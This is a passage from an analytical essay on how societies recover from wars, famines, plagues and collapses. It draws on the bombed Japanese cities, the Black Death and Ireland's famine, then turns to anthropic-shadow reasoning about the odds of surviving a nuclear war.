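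Economists have asked whether other bombed cities recovered as Hiroshima did. According to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, findings on the long-term effects of bombing are mixed. In an early and influential study published in 2002, Davis and Weinstein followed the populations of 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965. Bombers had left about 80 per cent of these cities virtually untouched and destroyed almost half the buildings in the 66 they targeted, so the economists could compare cities with very different amounts of damage.

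Davis and Weinstein wanted to know how much of a city's wartime loss persisted. If ρ is the lasting share, then, other things equal, a city's growth after the war should be (ρ − 1) times the change that the war caused. When the loss is permanent (ρ = 1), the multiplier is 0 and damaged cities grow no faster than the rest. When the loss disappears entirely (ρ = 0), the multiplier is −1 and each city grows back by as much as it shrank. Wartime growth also reflected trends unrelated to bombing, so they used only the part they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings per head.

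Their first estimate of the multiplier, for growth between 1947 and 1960, was −1.05, which implies full recovery within fifteen years of the war. When they allowed for how fast each city had been growing before the war, the estimate for 1960 was −0.76, a recovery of about three-quarters, and the estimate for 1965 was −1.03. Hiroshima and Nagasaki also returned to their pre-war growth paths, Hiroshima a little more slowly than most cities.

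This is strong evidence that people return to bombed places, but the study measures each city's size relative to other Japanese cities. If the whole country had become smaller or poorer, a bombed city that regained its relative size would still have counted as fully recovered. Deaths also averaged only 1 per cent of the population in the cities that suffered any, so most of the regrowth came from refugees who went home. Hiroshima and Nagasaki could not recover that way alone, because the bombs killed too many people. Davis and Weinstein put immediate deaths at 21 and 8.5 per cent, figures they regard as too low. Part of the new population must have come from births and from other parts of Japan.

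Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm (2004) ran a similar test on Germany. Bombing had a significant but temporary effect on city growth in West Germany, while East German cities did not rebound in this way. An earlier version of the paper, *The Strategic Bombing of German Cities during World War II* (2002), named the different post-war economic systems as the most likely reason. The two halves of Germany had been one country when the bombs fell, so a general tendency of damaged cities to recover cannot explain the difference.

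### What the quick recoveries had in common

West Germany, Japan and their bombed cities recovered while most of the world economy was intact. The United States, whose industry was undamaged, occupied both countries with its allies, sent food and later bought their exports. Both countries also kept much of their public administration. Japan's ministries kept working under the occupation. Germany's national government ceased to exist in 1945, but local officials kept working under Allied command until two new German states took over in 1949.

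The importance of official aid is harder to judge. Davis and Weinstein calculate that reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of the growth of Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki between 1947 and 1960, when these cities grew by 55 to 96 per cent. Their figure covers only money that the American and Japanese governments directed to particular places, so it leaves out most food aid, income support and industrial subsidies. Harwell's "outside assistance" is broader and includes the doctors, food and public order that came from the rest of Japan. The two findings are compatible, because Hiroshima may have needed little earmarked money to rebuild and still have depended on an undamaged hinterland.

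Defeated countries recovered about as quickly as the Japanese cities did. *The Costs of Major Wars* (Organski and Kugler, 1977) used 32 cases to trace how major wars changed the power of winners, losers and neutrals. Winners and neutrals gained or lost little. Losers fell behind at first, but the effects of defeat had worn off after fifteen to twenty years. Organski and Kugler called this the phoenix factor. Because they studied the power of states in the international system, their finding does not show how citizens lived.

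Jacek Kugler later narrowed the claim. With Kugler, Kook Kang and colleagues (2013), in *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict*, he studied the most severe international and civil wars since 1920. All the countries that fought regained their populations or overtook their former path. Their economies fared very differently:

- The most developed countries recovered within one generation, and foreign aid made little difference to them.
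- Less developed countries regained only part of their earlier performance, though aid could prompt recovery.
- The least developed fell into lasting poverty, and only massive and sustained aid helped.

The standard growth model, devised by the economist Robert Solow, predicts that countries that lose capital will catch up, because a new machine adds the most output where machines are scarce. Kugler and colleagues think that a model of overlapping generations fits the record better. In such models, one generation's savings provide the capital for the next. Where people earn barely enough to live on, they save too little to replace what the war destroyed, and the country stays poor. They add that the Second World War may be a poor guide to recovery in Iraq and Afghanistan. The same doubt applies to any forecast that treats the recoveries of Germany and Japan as typical.

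### Famines in states that kept working

Famine can kill huge numbers of people even while government continues to function. During the German siege of Leningrad, which began in September 1941, bombardment killed about 17,000 people, while hunger and cold killed about 800,000. Harwell points out that this happened although the city's social organisation survived and physical damage was relatively small. In Bengal in 1943, a typhoon, floods, crop disease and the loss of imports from Burma cut the rice supply by only about a tenth, but some three million people died over the following year because of soaring prices, bad distribution and the government's response.

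Ireland's famine affected its population for much longer. By Harwell's account, potato blight and bitterly cold winters in the 1840s brought an estimated 2.4 million people to starvation levels. About a million died, and more than a million emigrated. The island's population fell from over eight million in the 1841 census to about four and a half million in 1901, and it is still below its 1841 level.

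Ireland had much of what helped Germany and Japan recover. It belonged to the United Kingdom, one of the richest states of the time, its courts and police kept working during the famine, and most of the outside world was undamaged. But the government did not use its wealth to prevent mass starvation, and survivors could find better lives in undamaged countries, so people kept leaving for a century. Income per person still rose far above its pre-famine level, but the population did not recover.

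### Conquest and collapse

After 1492, smallpox, measles and other diseases from across the Atlantic struck the indigenous peoples of the Americas in repeated epidemics, while colonists killed, enslaved and displaced them. Estimates of the population before contact differ severalfold, but many scholars think it had fallen by around nine-tenths by the mid-seventeenth century. Some peoples ceased to exist as separate societies. Survivors of the Black Death in England could take over the land of the dead, but in much of the Americas colonists took the land and the power to govern, so the survivors could not recover in the same way.

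The collapse of the Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean shows how slow recovery can be when trading partners fail together. Kemp's (2025) history of societal collapse, *Goliath's Curse*, describes a network that included Egypt, the Mycenaean kingdoms of Greece, Crete, Assyria and Babylonia. It collapsed in under a century, beginning in about 1200 BCE. Egypt and Assyria survived but were weaker. In Greece the palaces fell and the script their clerks had used disappeared. Greeks did not write again until they adopted an alphabet some four centuries later. Greek society eventually flourished again under new institutions, but more than a dozen generations lived in between.

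The city of Rome shrank from around a million people to 30,000 as the western empire fell, and did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s, some 1,400 years after the collapse. This is the longest recovery among the well-known cases, but it exaggerates how badly the region fared. Rome had grown so large because its empire sent it grain and taxes, and without the empire there was no reason for a city of that size. Japanese cities, by contrast, kept their harbours, plains and markets after the bombing, so people had reasons to move back.

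People's experience of Rome's fall also varied enormously by place. Kemp imagines a woman born in Roman Britain in 360 who grew up among Latin speakers, coins and bathhouses. By the age of sixty, she would have lived in a country without large towns or currency. An aristocrat in southern France might have noticed little change except in who collected his taxes. The eastern empire lasted another thousand years.

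Cahokia, a city near the Mississippi, never recovered. In the late eleventh century it had between 10,000 and 15,000 people and nearly 200 earthen mounds. Half its population left within fifty years of the first signs of instability. Little more than a century after that, the site and a large area to its south-east were empty. The wider culture that began there survived among other Native American communities, but they did not rebuild the city.

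### Statistical studies of recovery

Any single case can be countered with another, so researchers have tried to measure recovery across many disasters at once. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) has the longest record, using radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites in 16 regions and covering 30,000 years. More people leave more datable remains, so the number of dates from a period is a rough index of population. The paper defines a downturn as a period when this index falls significantly below the growth path that a statistical model predicts.

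They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years. Twenty-nine lasted more than five centuries. In two-thirds of the downturns, the index never fell by more than half. In 86 per cent, it was lower at the end than at the start, often because another downturn interrupted the recovery, though about 40 per cent of populations had regained at least nine-tenths of their earlier level by the end. Slow and incomplete recovery therefore looks normal, but the figures are compatible with long-run growth, because a downturn ends when the index returns to the expected range and the population may go on growing afterwards.

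Populations that suffered frequent downturns withstood later ones better and recovered from them faster. Farming and herding societies had more downturns than others, which may be how they became more resilient. The sample does not consistently support either optimists or pessimists. It includes only regions with a reported downturn, so it cannot show how often societies avoid decline altogether. Radiocarbon dates also cannot distinguish deaths from emigration or show the survivors' standard of living. Riris and colleagues note that the depopulation of indigenous groups across the Americas also took centuries, which fits the slow pattern.

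Economists can measure output directly for recent centuries, but they have to choose what counts as recovery. If an economy that normally grows by 2 per cent a year loses a fifth of its output, it will regain its old level after about eleven years of normal growth. It will still be a fifth below where it would have been without the disaster, and that gap will remain unless it grows faster than normal for a while. When people say that an economy recovers, they usually mean only that it returns to its old level. Most researchers study the harder question of whether output returns to its former path.

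Societies usually took a long time to recover. Ćorić (2020) examined extreme economic crises in two datasets, one covering 38 countries over two centuries and the other 182 countries since the Second World War. On average, the loss of output rose above 26 per cent in the first few years, stayed above 20 per cent for as long as twenty years, and took more than fifty years to disappear.

Studies of war have reached conflicting results, partly because of how researchers code the data. *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) found that losses from financial crises and some political crises persist, but that output partly rebounds after civil wars. In a comment under the same title, Mueller (2012) showed that the paper had miscoded civil wars. With the error corrected, the average civil war reduced output by 18 per cent, more than any other kind of crisis in the paper.

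Naked Capitalism's *The Economic Consequences of War* (2022) reports on a database of nearly 400 wars over two centuries. Economists estimated each war's economic damage by combining peaceful countries into a stand-in that resembled the country at war before the fighting, then comparing the two afterwards. Wars fought on a country's own territory significantly reduced output per person, and civil wars did longer-lasting damage than wars between states. The researchers think some conventional methods have significantly understated the long-term harm.

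The International Monetary Fund reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 about wars since 1945. It found that they reduced output more than financial crises or severe natural disasters did. Output rebounds where peace holds, though often only modestly compared with the loss, and recovery stalls where fighting resumes.

### The reference-class problem

A forecaster who asks "how long does recovery take?" gets a different answer from each group of cases:

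| Past cases | Recovery | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Bombed Japanese cities | Relative size regained within 20 years | Davis and Weinstein |
| Losers of major wars | Effects of defeat gone in 15–20 years | Organski and Kugler |
| Least-developed countries after severe wars | Numbers regained, lasting poverty | Kugler and colleagues |
| Extreme economic crises | Output loss gone after more than 50 years | Ćorić |
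| Prehistoric downturns | Median of 98 years, most ending below the earlier level | Riris and colleagues |

Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Any event belongs to many classes with their own records, and a forecaster cannot tell from the records alone which class to use. A nuclear war would involve bombed cities, defeated states and an economic crisis, so a forecaster could defend using any of the first four rows. One who chose by type of weapon would use Hiroshima, and one who chose by share of the population killed might use the Black Death.

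Past cases suggest several reasons why some societies recovered faster than others. Those that recovered quickly could draw on undamaged places for food, goods and people. They were already rich and skilled, so they could save enough to replace what they had lost. Their disasters ended, whereas plague kept returning to Egypt, and epidemics and conquest continued for generations in the Americas. Their survivors also kept their land and some power over how the country was run, and governments let farmers and townspeople trade. Ireland shows that these conditions do not guarantee that a population will recover, since people can leave for undamaged places as well as receive help from them.

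Hirshleifer drew a related distinction between community-wide disasters, where the larger society supports the victims, and society-wide ones, which threaten the larger society itself. Hamburg and Hiroshima were community-wide disasters, while Germany and Japan suffered society-wide ones but could still get support from the world economy. Of the conditions that helped these places recover, outside support is the one a general nuclear war would be most likely to remove. Among the cases here, the Bronze Age collapse comes closest to showing what happens without it, because so many trading partners failed together.

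Bronze Age Greece is an imperfect comparison because it had few literate people and a tiny fraction of modern knowledge, and Kugler and colleagues found that the most developed societies recover best. Recovery from a nuclear war would probably be closer to post-war Germany's if wealth and skill matter most, and closer to that of Greece after 1200 BCE if outside help matters most. No past disaster has struck both a rich industrial society and most of the countries that could have helped it, so we can't tell from history which matters more.

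## What do total population figures leave out?

World population totals make a disaster look smaller, and the recovery quicker, than it was for the people who lived through it. In every recorded catastrophe, world population either dipped slightly or kept rising. People who argue from past catastrophes treat this as their best evidence, and using the total lets a forecaster avoid choosing among past cases.

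### How much of humanity each catastrophe killed

The Black Death killed roughly 10 per cent of humanity, the largest share of any recorded disaster. *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?* (Fabiano, 2023) adds up that figure by region. The third of Europeans who died made up 5.5 per cent of the world's population. The Middle East and North Africa add 1.5 points if they also lost a third of their people, and China adds about 3 if its death rate was half of Europe's. The figure for China is a guess, because hardly any records survive for Asia. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of humanity died.

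Some published figures are much higher. Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023) puts deaths in Europe alone at about 50 million, which would be more than a tenth of humanity. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) lists 75 to 200 million deaths in a world of 392 million, or 19 to 51 per cent. Fabiano considers a toll of 44 per cent nearly impossible, and the pollen evidence from Poland and Spain also favours the lower figures.

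Historians disagree most about the Justinianic plague, which was caused by the same bacterium as the Black Death. It reached Constantinople, capital of the Eastern Roman Empire, in 542 and returned in waves until about 750. *Modeling the Justinianic Plague* (White and Mordechai, 2020) describes a "maximalist" camp, which holds that the plague killed 15 to 100 million people within a few years, a quarter to a half of the empire's population. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* repeats that range and puts the toll at about 19 per cent of humanity.

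These figures are inconsistent. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* gives a low estimate of 5.6 million deaths in the first wave, or 20 per cent of the empire, which implies a population of 28 million. Half of that population would be 14 million people, about 7 per cent of the world. Fabiano puts the combined population of Europe, North Africa and the Middle East at 54 million in the year 500, so 100 million deaths are possible only as a total over many generations.

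Fabiano's range of 0.6 to 4.4 per cent divides the deaths by everyone born between 541 and 750, so it is not comparable with the other shares, which divide by the people alive at one time. A simpler calculation by Fabiano, in which the plague kills a fifth of the people in a fifth of the world, gives 4 per cent, but Fabiano thinks even that is too high. Other sceptics point out that inscriptions from the period and pollen in lake beds do not show a major fall in population.

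Estimates of the share of humanity killed by the 1918 influenza run from 1 to 5 per cent. In 2002 Johnson and Mueller added up death tolls from around the world, reached about 50 million, and suggested without explanation that the true toll might be 100 million. In 2018 Spreeuwenberg and colleagues put it at 17.5 million, or 0.9 per cent of humanity. They argue that any figure above 25 million requires implausible assumptions, such as that the disease was deadliest among children.

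Estimates of deaths in the Second World War run from about 50 to 85 million. They differ mainly in their figures for China and the Soviet Union, and in how many deaths from famine and disease they include. The U.S. Census Bureau lists a world population of 2,300 million for 1940, so the war killed between 2 and 4 per cent of the world's people.

The Census Bureau's table of historical estimates also gives the world's total population around the time of each event. The totals below for 500 to 1400 come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 demographic atlas.

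| Catastrophe | Likely share of humanity killed | Highest estimate | World population before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justinianic plague, first wave | 3–4% | 47% | 190 million (500), 200 million (600) |
| Black Death | about 10% | 51% | 360 million (1300), 350 million (1400) |
| 1918 influenza | 1–3% | 5% | 1,750 million (1910), 1,860 million (1920) |
| Second World War | about 3% | 4% | 2,300 million (1940), about 2,500 million (1950) |

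### Scale

A regional disaster looks small in a world total if the region is small. If a region of 80 million people, in a world of 400 million, loses half its population, 40 million people die and the world total falls by 10 per cent. The total would fall by the same amount if every country lost a tenth of its people, but far more societies would still be able to function.

A catastrophe in a small place can be too small to detect in estimates of world population. *Demographic Shocks*, by the demographer Livi-Bacci, puts excess deaths in the Irish famine at about 1.1 million, or 13.4 per cent of the island's people. The Census Bureau's estimates of world population in 1850 range from 1,128 to 1,402 million, a gap about 250 times the famine's death toll.

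### Time

Most estimates of world population before 1700 are a century apart, so they can miss a sharp fall in between. Suppose a population of 100 million in 1300 grows by 0.5 per cent a year and reaches 128 million in 1350, when plague kills 30 per cent and leaves 90 million. If growth then resumes at the same rate, the population reaches 115 million by 1400. Someone who had only the figures for 1300 and 1400 would see growth of 15 per cent and no sign of the plague.

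Scholars' methods smooth the estimates further. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compares six datasets, finds that all of them rest on educated guesswork, and calls the quality of long-run estimates "surprisingly poor". Few if any of the datasets are independent, since later compilers adjusted earlier figures. The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben collected published figures for each country, then "drew a curve through these figures and extended it into the past". Colin Clark often assumed a growth rate for places and periods without data.

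Neither method can reveal a population decline that the compiler did not already believe in. Biraben gives the same total, 206 million, for 400, 500 and 600, but this is not evidence that the Justinianic plague was mild. Biraben did know of a catastrophe in the fourteenth century, and his total falls by 16 per cent, from 443 million in 1340 to 374 million in 1400. McEvedy and Jones give a fall of 3 per cent between 1300 and 1400. An optimist who says that the Black Death barely reduced world population is relying on McEvedy and Jones's guess over Biraben's.

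### Replacement

Births can restore a population's size, but they don't undo the deaths. In Livi-Bacci's account of a typical epidemic in a society with high mortality, couples put off marrying and conceive fewer children while people are dying, then both marriages and conceptions rebound within a year or two. Widows and widowers remarry, and young people who have inherited land can afford to start a household. Deaths also drop below their usual level for a while, because the epidemic has already killed many of the frail.

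Births offset deaths in population totals even during a disaster. Between 1914 and 1923, war, revolution, influenza and famine caused some 16 million excess deaths in what became the Soviet Union, but its population fell by only 4 to 6 million, about a third of the number of deaths.

Population totals can also hide deaths when migrants replace the dead. *Effects of Disasters*, a chapter by historians, describes epidemics in European cities that killed mainly the poor, and new poor migrants then took their places. The chapter also describes harm to survivors that population totals don't measure. People born during the Chinese famine of 1958–61 grew up shorter than others, had more high blood pressure, and earned less as adults.

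### Growth elsewhere

In a world total, growth in one region can offset a collapse in another. Our World in Data puts the population of the Americas at about 54 million before Columbus and 5.6 million in 1600. The loss of some 48 million people was about a tenth of humanity, a share similar to the Black Death's, though spread over a century. Yet McEvedy and Jones estimate that the world's population rose by 28 per cent between 1500 and 1600, and Biraben estimates 26 per cent, because numbers grew elsewhere.

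Part of that smooth rise may come from compilers underestimating the initial population of the Americas. Newberry suspects that some earlier estimates reflected the idea that the land had belonged to nobody before Europeans conquered it. If so, the totals leave out many of the dead.

The same effect appears on a smaller scale in the First World War. Between 1913 and 1920, the population of Europe excluding Russia fell by 0.7 per cent while that of the United States rose by 9.3 per cent, so their combined population grew despite Europe's loss.

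### Averages

Income per person can rise because people have died, most simply when a disaster kills the poor. If 50 people in a village earn 10 coins a year and 50 earn 30, the average is 20. If a famine then kills 25 of the poorer villagers, the average rises to just over 23, although nobody earns more than before. Real famines also kill unevenly. In Bangladesh in 1974, death rates were far higher among wage labourers than among farmers.

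Output per head can also rise because survivors inherit land and tools, as they did in England after the Black Death. *Effects of Disasters* compares the plague with a skin disease that killed almost half the sheep in England and Wales in 1279–80. The disease ruined the wool trade, and estimated output per head fell by 18 per cent, from $828 to $679 in 1990 dollars. When plague killed about half the people seventy years later, output per head rose. Someone who judged the two disasters by output per head would conclude that losing the sheep was worse.

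Ireland shows the same divergence over a longer period. Livi-Bacci cites estimates that Irish income per person rose from 84 per cent of the average for fifteen European countries in 1820 to 97 per cent in 1900. The population nearly halved between 1841 and 1901. Emigrants often did well abroad, and those who stayed gained from higher incomes, but the average leaves out the million who starved, and whether gains to survivors can make up for those deaths is a moral question.

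### How long recovery takes

The time that a population needs to regain its size depends on the share it lost and on how fast it grows afterwards. If a population loses a share *d* of its people and then grows at a steady rate *r*, its size after *t* years, relative to the original, is (1 − *d*) multiplied by *e* to the power *rt*. Setting this equal to 1 gives the recovery time:

*t* = −ln(1 − *d*) / *r*

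A population that loses half its people and then grows at 0.5 per cent a year takes −ln(1 − 0.5) / 0.005, or about 139 years, to return to its former size. The table gives recovery times for other cases.

| Growth per year | After losing 10% | After losing 40% | After losing 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 | 511 | 693 |
| 0.5% | 21 | 102 | 139 |
| 1% | 11 | 51 | 69 |
| 2% | 5 | 26 | 35 |

By Newberry's figures, farming societies typically grew by 0.1 per cent a year, and at most by about 0.5 per cent. Since the industrial revolution, growth has typically been about 1 per cent a year and has rarely passed 2. The growth rate in the bottom row is therefore exceptional, and optimists who expect populations to recover within a generation or two are assuming something close to it.

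The formula also assumes that growth starts at once. Livi-Bacci reports how many sons survived English landholders who died in the plague era. Before 1350, every 100 landholders who died left well over 100 surviving sons. The number dropped below 100 in the early 1350s, reached 68 in 1381–85, and did not pass 100 again until 1446–50. For most of a century *r* was negative, so the formula gives no recovery time for that period.

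Many rich countries are in a similar position today without any epidemic. Livi-Bacci compares the number of children under five with the number of adults aged 30 to 34, roughly their parents' generation. In 1945, ten rich countries together had 116 girls for every 100 women in these age groups. The 1945 figure leaves out boys and men because military deaths would distort it. In 2000 there were 78 children for every 100 adults, and about 55 in Germany, Italy and Spain. Fertility in most of the ten has fallen since then. The countries that recovered from the Second World War had more children relative to adults than they have now. Without higher birth rates or immigration, a rich country that lost half its people today would keep shrinking.

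Like output, a population can regain its old size and still be far below the path it would have followed without the disaster. If a population loses half its people and then grows at 0.5 per cent a year, it regains its old size after 139 years, but without the disaster it would have doubled in that time. How soon it catches up depends on how much faster it grows than it otherwise would have. If it grows at 1 per cent instead of 0.5, it regains its old size in 69 years but needs 139 to rejoin its former path.

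How far a population still has to recover can depend heavily on the level chosen as the target. In 1923 the Soviet population was 4 to 6 million below its 1914 level, but some 28 million below the level it would have reached if births and deaths had followed their pre-war trends.

Optimists can fairly object that the population a country would have reached without a disaster is hypothetical. Ireland's population grew from 3.2 million in 1751 to 8.2 million in 1841. At that rate it would have reached about 15 million by 1901, when the census counted 4.5 million. Few historians would attribute the whole difference to the famine, since emigration and the age of marriage were already rising before the potato crop failed. A careful account should compare the later population with both the pre-disaster population and the projected one, and state the growth rate it assumes.

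### Who gained and who lost

*Effects of Disasters* separates two levels at which historians can judge a recovery. They can look at the aggregate level, for instance whether a society's total output returned, or at the distributive level, which concerns which groups gained or lost. The two can move in opposite directions, and this does not always support pessimism. After the Black Death, England's total output shrank while many labourers became better off.

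Rebuilding after a disaster often moves resources from one group to another. Several poor neighbourhoods of Lisbon were not rebuilt after the 1755 earthquake because builders used the land for more prestigious projects. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the Sri Lankan government moved fishing communities inland, and hotels replaced their villages. Both cases could count as recovery if measured by the number of buildings or by national income.

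Gains from the Black Death were uneven even among workers. Women's wages rose less than men's. Credit became cheaper for many townspeople in western Europe, while the cost of living rose for much of the countryside. Historians' evidence for rising living standards comes disproportionately from adult men in towns who had particular skills, so the wage series only partly represents workers as a whole.

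Death rates can mislead in the same way. Women have often survived famines at higher rates than men, which makes them look better off, but *Effects of Disasters* notes that women in Chinese famines of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries could often get grain only by submitting to rape or other sexual abuse.

### The case for totals

A world population total is the right evidence for whether the species survives. Extinction requires everyone to die, so deaths in one region matter only as a share of the whole, and growth elsewhere compensates for them. Disputes over death tolls also matter less, since even on the highest estimate for the Black Death, about 190 million people remained alive. The Quartz essay compares humans to ants, which people can kill in huge numbers without endangering the species because ants are numerous and live everywhere. The comparison is apt for the claim that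 humans would survive, but that claim requires only that some people remain alive, whatever their living conditions.

Totals also help keep vivid stories from misleading us. Hirshleifer wrote of the plague in his 1966 paper, in a sentence that DBx reprints, that chroniclers tend to record "the extreme and unusual as opposed to the typical". Later research supports him. Accounts of the Black Death in the manner of Boccaccio, the Florentine writer who described families abandoning their sick, led historians to expect a collapse of law and morals. According to *Effects of Disasters*, studies that count cases cast doubt on claims that crime rose or legal institutions broke down, and other studies have found that some doctors and neighbours went on caring for the sick. A count also gives everyone equal weight, including labourers whom no chronicler mentioned.

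Totals can reflect chroniclers' exaggerations. The historian Procopius, an eyewitness, wrote that plague deaths in Constantinople reached 5,000 a day and later more than 10,000. At a steady 5,000 a day, the three worst months would have killed 450,000 people in a city of about 500,000. Another eyewitness, John of Ephesus, put the dead at 300,000. White and Mordechai find that the maximalists' tolls for the whole empire rest on anecdotes like these and on simple comparisons with the Black Death. They tested these accounts by modeling how plague spreads. In these models, bubonic plague, which rat fleas carry, could have killed as many people as the maximalists claim, but most such outbreaks ended sooner than the four months Procopius reported. The results varied widely, and White and Mordechai doubt that the plague struck every city alike.

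Local death rates from tax lists and burial registers offer the same protection against the chroniclers, and they don't average Trento with Verona.

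## Does having survived before show that we would survive again?

Humanity has survived every catastrophe so far. An optimist can use that record to estimate the probability of surviving the next one, with a formula that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century.

### The rule of succession

Laplace's rule of succession applies to a repeated event with two possible outcomes, such as a society recovering or failing to recover. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of failure and that, before the first trial, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. If *f* of the first *n* trials fail, the chance that the next one fails is (*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2). That is 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent, after ten recoveries and no failures, and 1 in 52 after fifty. The rule also gives an even chance that a run of ten recoveries will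 continue for at least eleven more.

The answer depends on how the forecaster counts past survivals. Counting the Black Death as one trial lowers the estimated chance of failure only from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3. Counting each of ten kingdoms that came through it as a separate trial lowers the estimate to 1 in 12, though the evidence is the same. The ten kingdoms were hardly independent, since they shared a disease and traded with one another.

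A different criticism is that the rule is too pessimistic about things that have never happened. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule always starts at 50 per cent, so in 1950, the first year after two countries had nuclear weapons, it would have given an even chance of nuclear war within the year. The essay recommends adding a number *M* to the bottom of the fraction, chosen from relevant history, such as how often the two strongest countries have started all-out wars with each other. With *M* at 50, the first-year chance is about 1 in 50.

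An optimist could make the same adjustment for recovery. Someone who first estimated that about 1 in 50 societies fails to recover would lower that estimate to 1 in 62 after ten recoveries. But nearly all of their confidence would still come from the starting guess.

The most important assumption is that the next case resembles the earlier ones, none of which was a general nuclear war. If nuclear war is a different kind of event, there are no relevant trials, and the rule gives its starting value, a 1 in 2 chance of failing to recover. A forecaster who thinks it equally likely that nuclear war does or does not belong with past disasters should average the two answers, which gives 29 per cent. With a hundred past recoveries instead of ten, the average is still over 25 per cent, because a longer list of plagues and conventional wars doesn't show whether nuclear war belongs on it.

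### The anthropic shadow

The record of human survival is also biased, because a disaster that killed everyone would have left no historians to record it. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity has always survived, whether the risk was tiny or enormous. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), the astronomer Milan Ćirković and the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom model the problem mathematically. Their example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Indonesia, some 74,000 years ago. They suppose that the chance of such an eruption in a given million years, *P*, is 0.5, and that humanity's chance of surviving it, *Q*, is 0.1.

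Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. An eruption happens on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. That leaves 550 planets with someone to study the past, and on only 50 of them, or 1 in 11, will geologists find traces of an eruption. In symbols, the chance that there was an eruption, given that somebody is there to ask, is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

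The true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter. It grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. They conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity.

The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that particle accelerators could not set off a collapse of the physical vacuum, a hypothetical event that would destroy the Earth. They reasoned that cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for about 4.5 billion years without setting one off. Ćirković and colleagues reply that Earth's survival is not reassuring evidence, because nobody could have observed any other outcome.

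The correction is largest for the deadliest events. If humanity is certain to survive an event (*Q* = 1), the overconfidence parameter is 1 and there is nothing to correct. The Black Death came nowhere near killing everyone, so a historian estimating how often plagues of that size occur can ignore the shadow. The shadow matters for disasters close to the extinction threshold, where the most severe forecasts of nuclear war would fall.

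Toba may be the closest humanity has come to that threshold. Ćirković and colleagues cite an estimate that the eruption cut the human population to about 1,000, but later work has weakened the case for such a crash. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time.

### Is survival evidence?

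The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. He starts from a familiar illustration of selection effects, in which Sarah fishes a pond with a net whose holes are six inches wide and catches only fish longer than six inches. Her catch is little or no evidence about whether the pond has smaller fish. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone can't determine what she should believe, which depends on all her evidence.

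Thomas thinks that humanity is in the position of Sarah with the well-designed net. People's survival over so many generations is itself evidence that deadly events are rare. Survivors should expect to find fewer disasters in their past than the real rate would suggest, but they are also much more likely to exist if the real rate is low. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel.

Suppose, as before, that each eruption leaves humanity a 10 per cent chance of survival, and that people look back over eleven periods of a million years each and find one eruption. The frequency they observe is 1 in 11. Is the true chance per period also 1 in 11, or is it 1 in 2, as the overconfidence parameter seems to suggest?

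| Finding | Probability if the true chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the true chance is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that humanity survived | 39% | 10% |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

Among survivors, a single eruption in eleven periods is about four times as likely if the true chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 as it is if the chance is 1 in 11. This is the effect Ćirković and colleagues identified. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11. Together, the survival and the single eruption favour 1 in 11 by 72 to 1, so people are right to trust the observed frequency. Thomas calls the mistake of considering only the first comparison base-rate neglect, because it means updating on new evidence while ignoring how probable each hypothesis already was.

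Thomas also imagines a Martian named Jill, whose planet faces no risk of extinction, studying the history of Earth. Her existence does not depend on human survival, so she could have found that humanity had died out. She can therefore estimate how often eruptions occur without correcting for a selection effect. A human who knows the same history has the same evidence, except that he also knows he is the human and not the Martian, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect the estimate.

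Thomas admits that a full analysis depends on disputed theoretical choices. On some views, a person who learns which of the world's people he is should shift his belief towards worlds containing fewer people. Disasters change how many people there are, so on those views even Jill could not reason about eruptions as she would about coin tosses. Thomas replies that we should be able to reason about chances in the ordinary way without first settling what to believe if we had no idea who we were.

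The mathematics in *Anthropic Shadow* partly supports him. In a more general version of the model, Ćirković and colleagues treat both the frequency and the deadliness of disasters as unknown, start with every combination equally plausible, and include survival in the evidence. If people have survived *k* disasters, the average chance that the next one is lethal is then 1 / (*k* + 2), which is Laplace's rule again. After ten disasters it is 1 in 12.

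The answer therefore depends on whether we count our own survival as evidence or take it for granted. The simple rule stands if we count it, but if we take it for granted, having survived ten disasters is no evidence of how deadly such disasters are. The Martian example is a strong reason to count it, since the history of Earth should support the same conclusions whoever reads it. Optimists can therefore set aside the objection that a record of survival is worthless as evidence, but their argument still requires nuclear war to resemble the disasters in that record.

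### The bound on natural extinction

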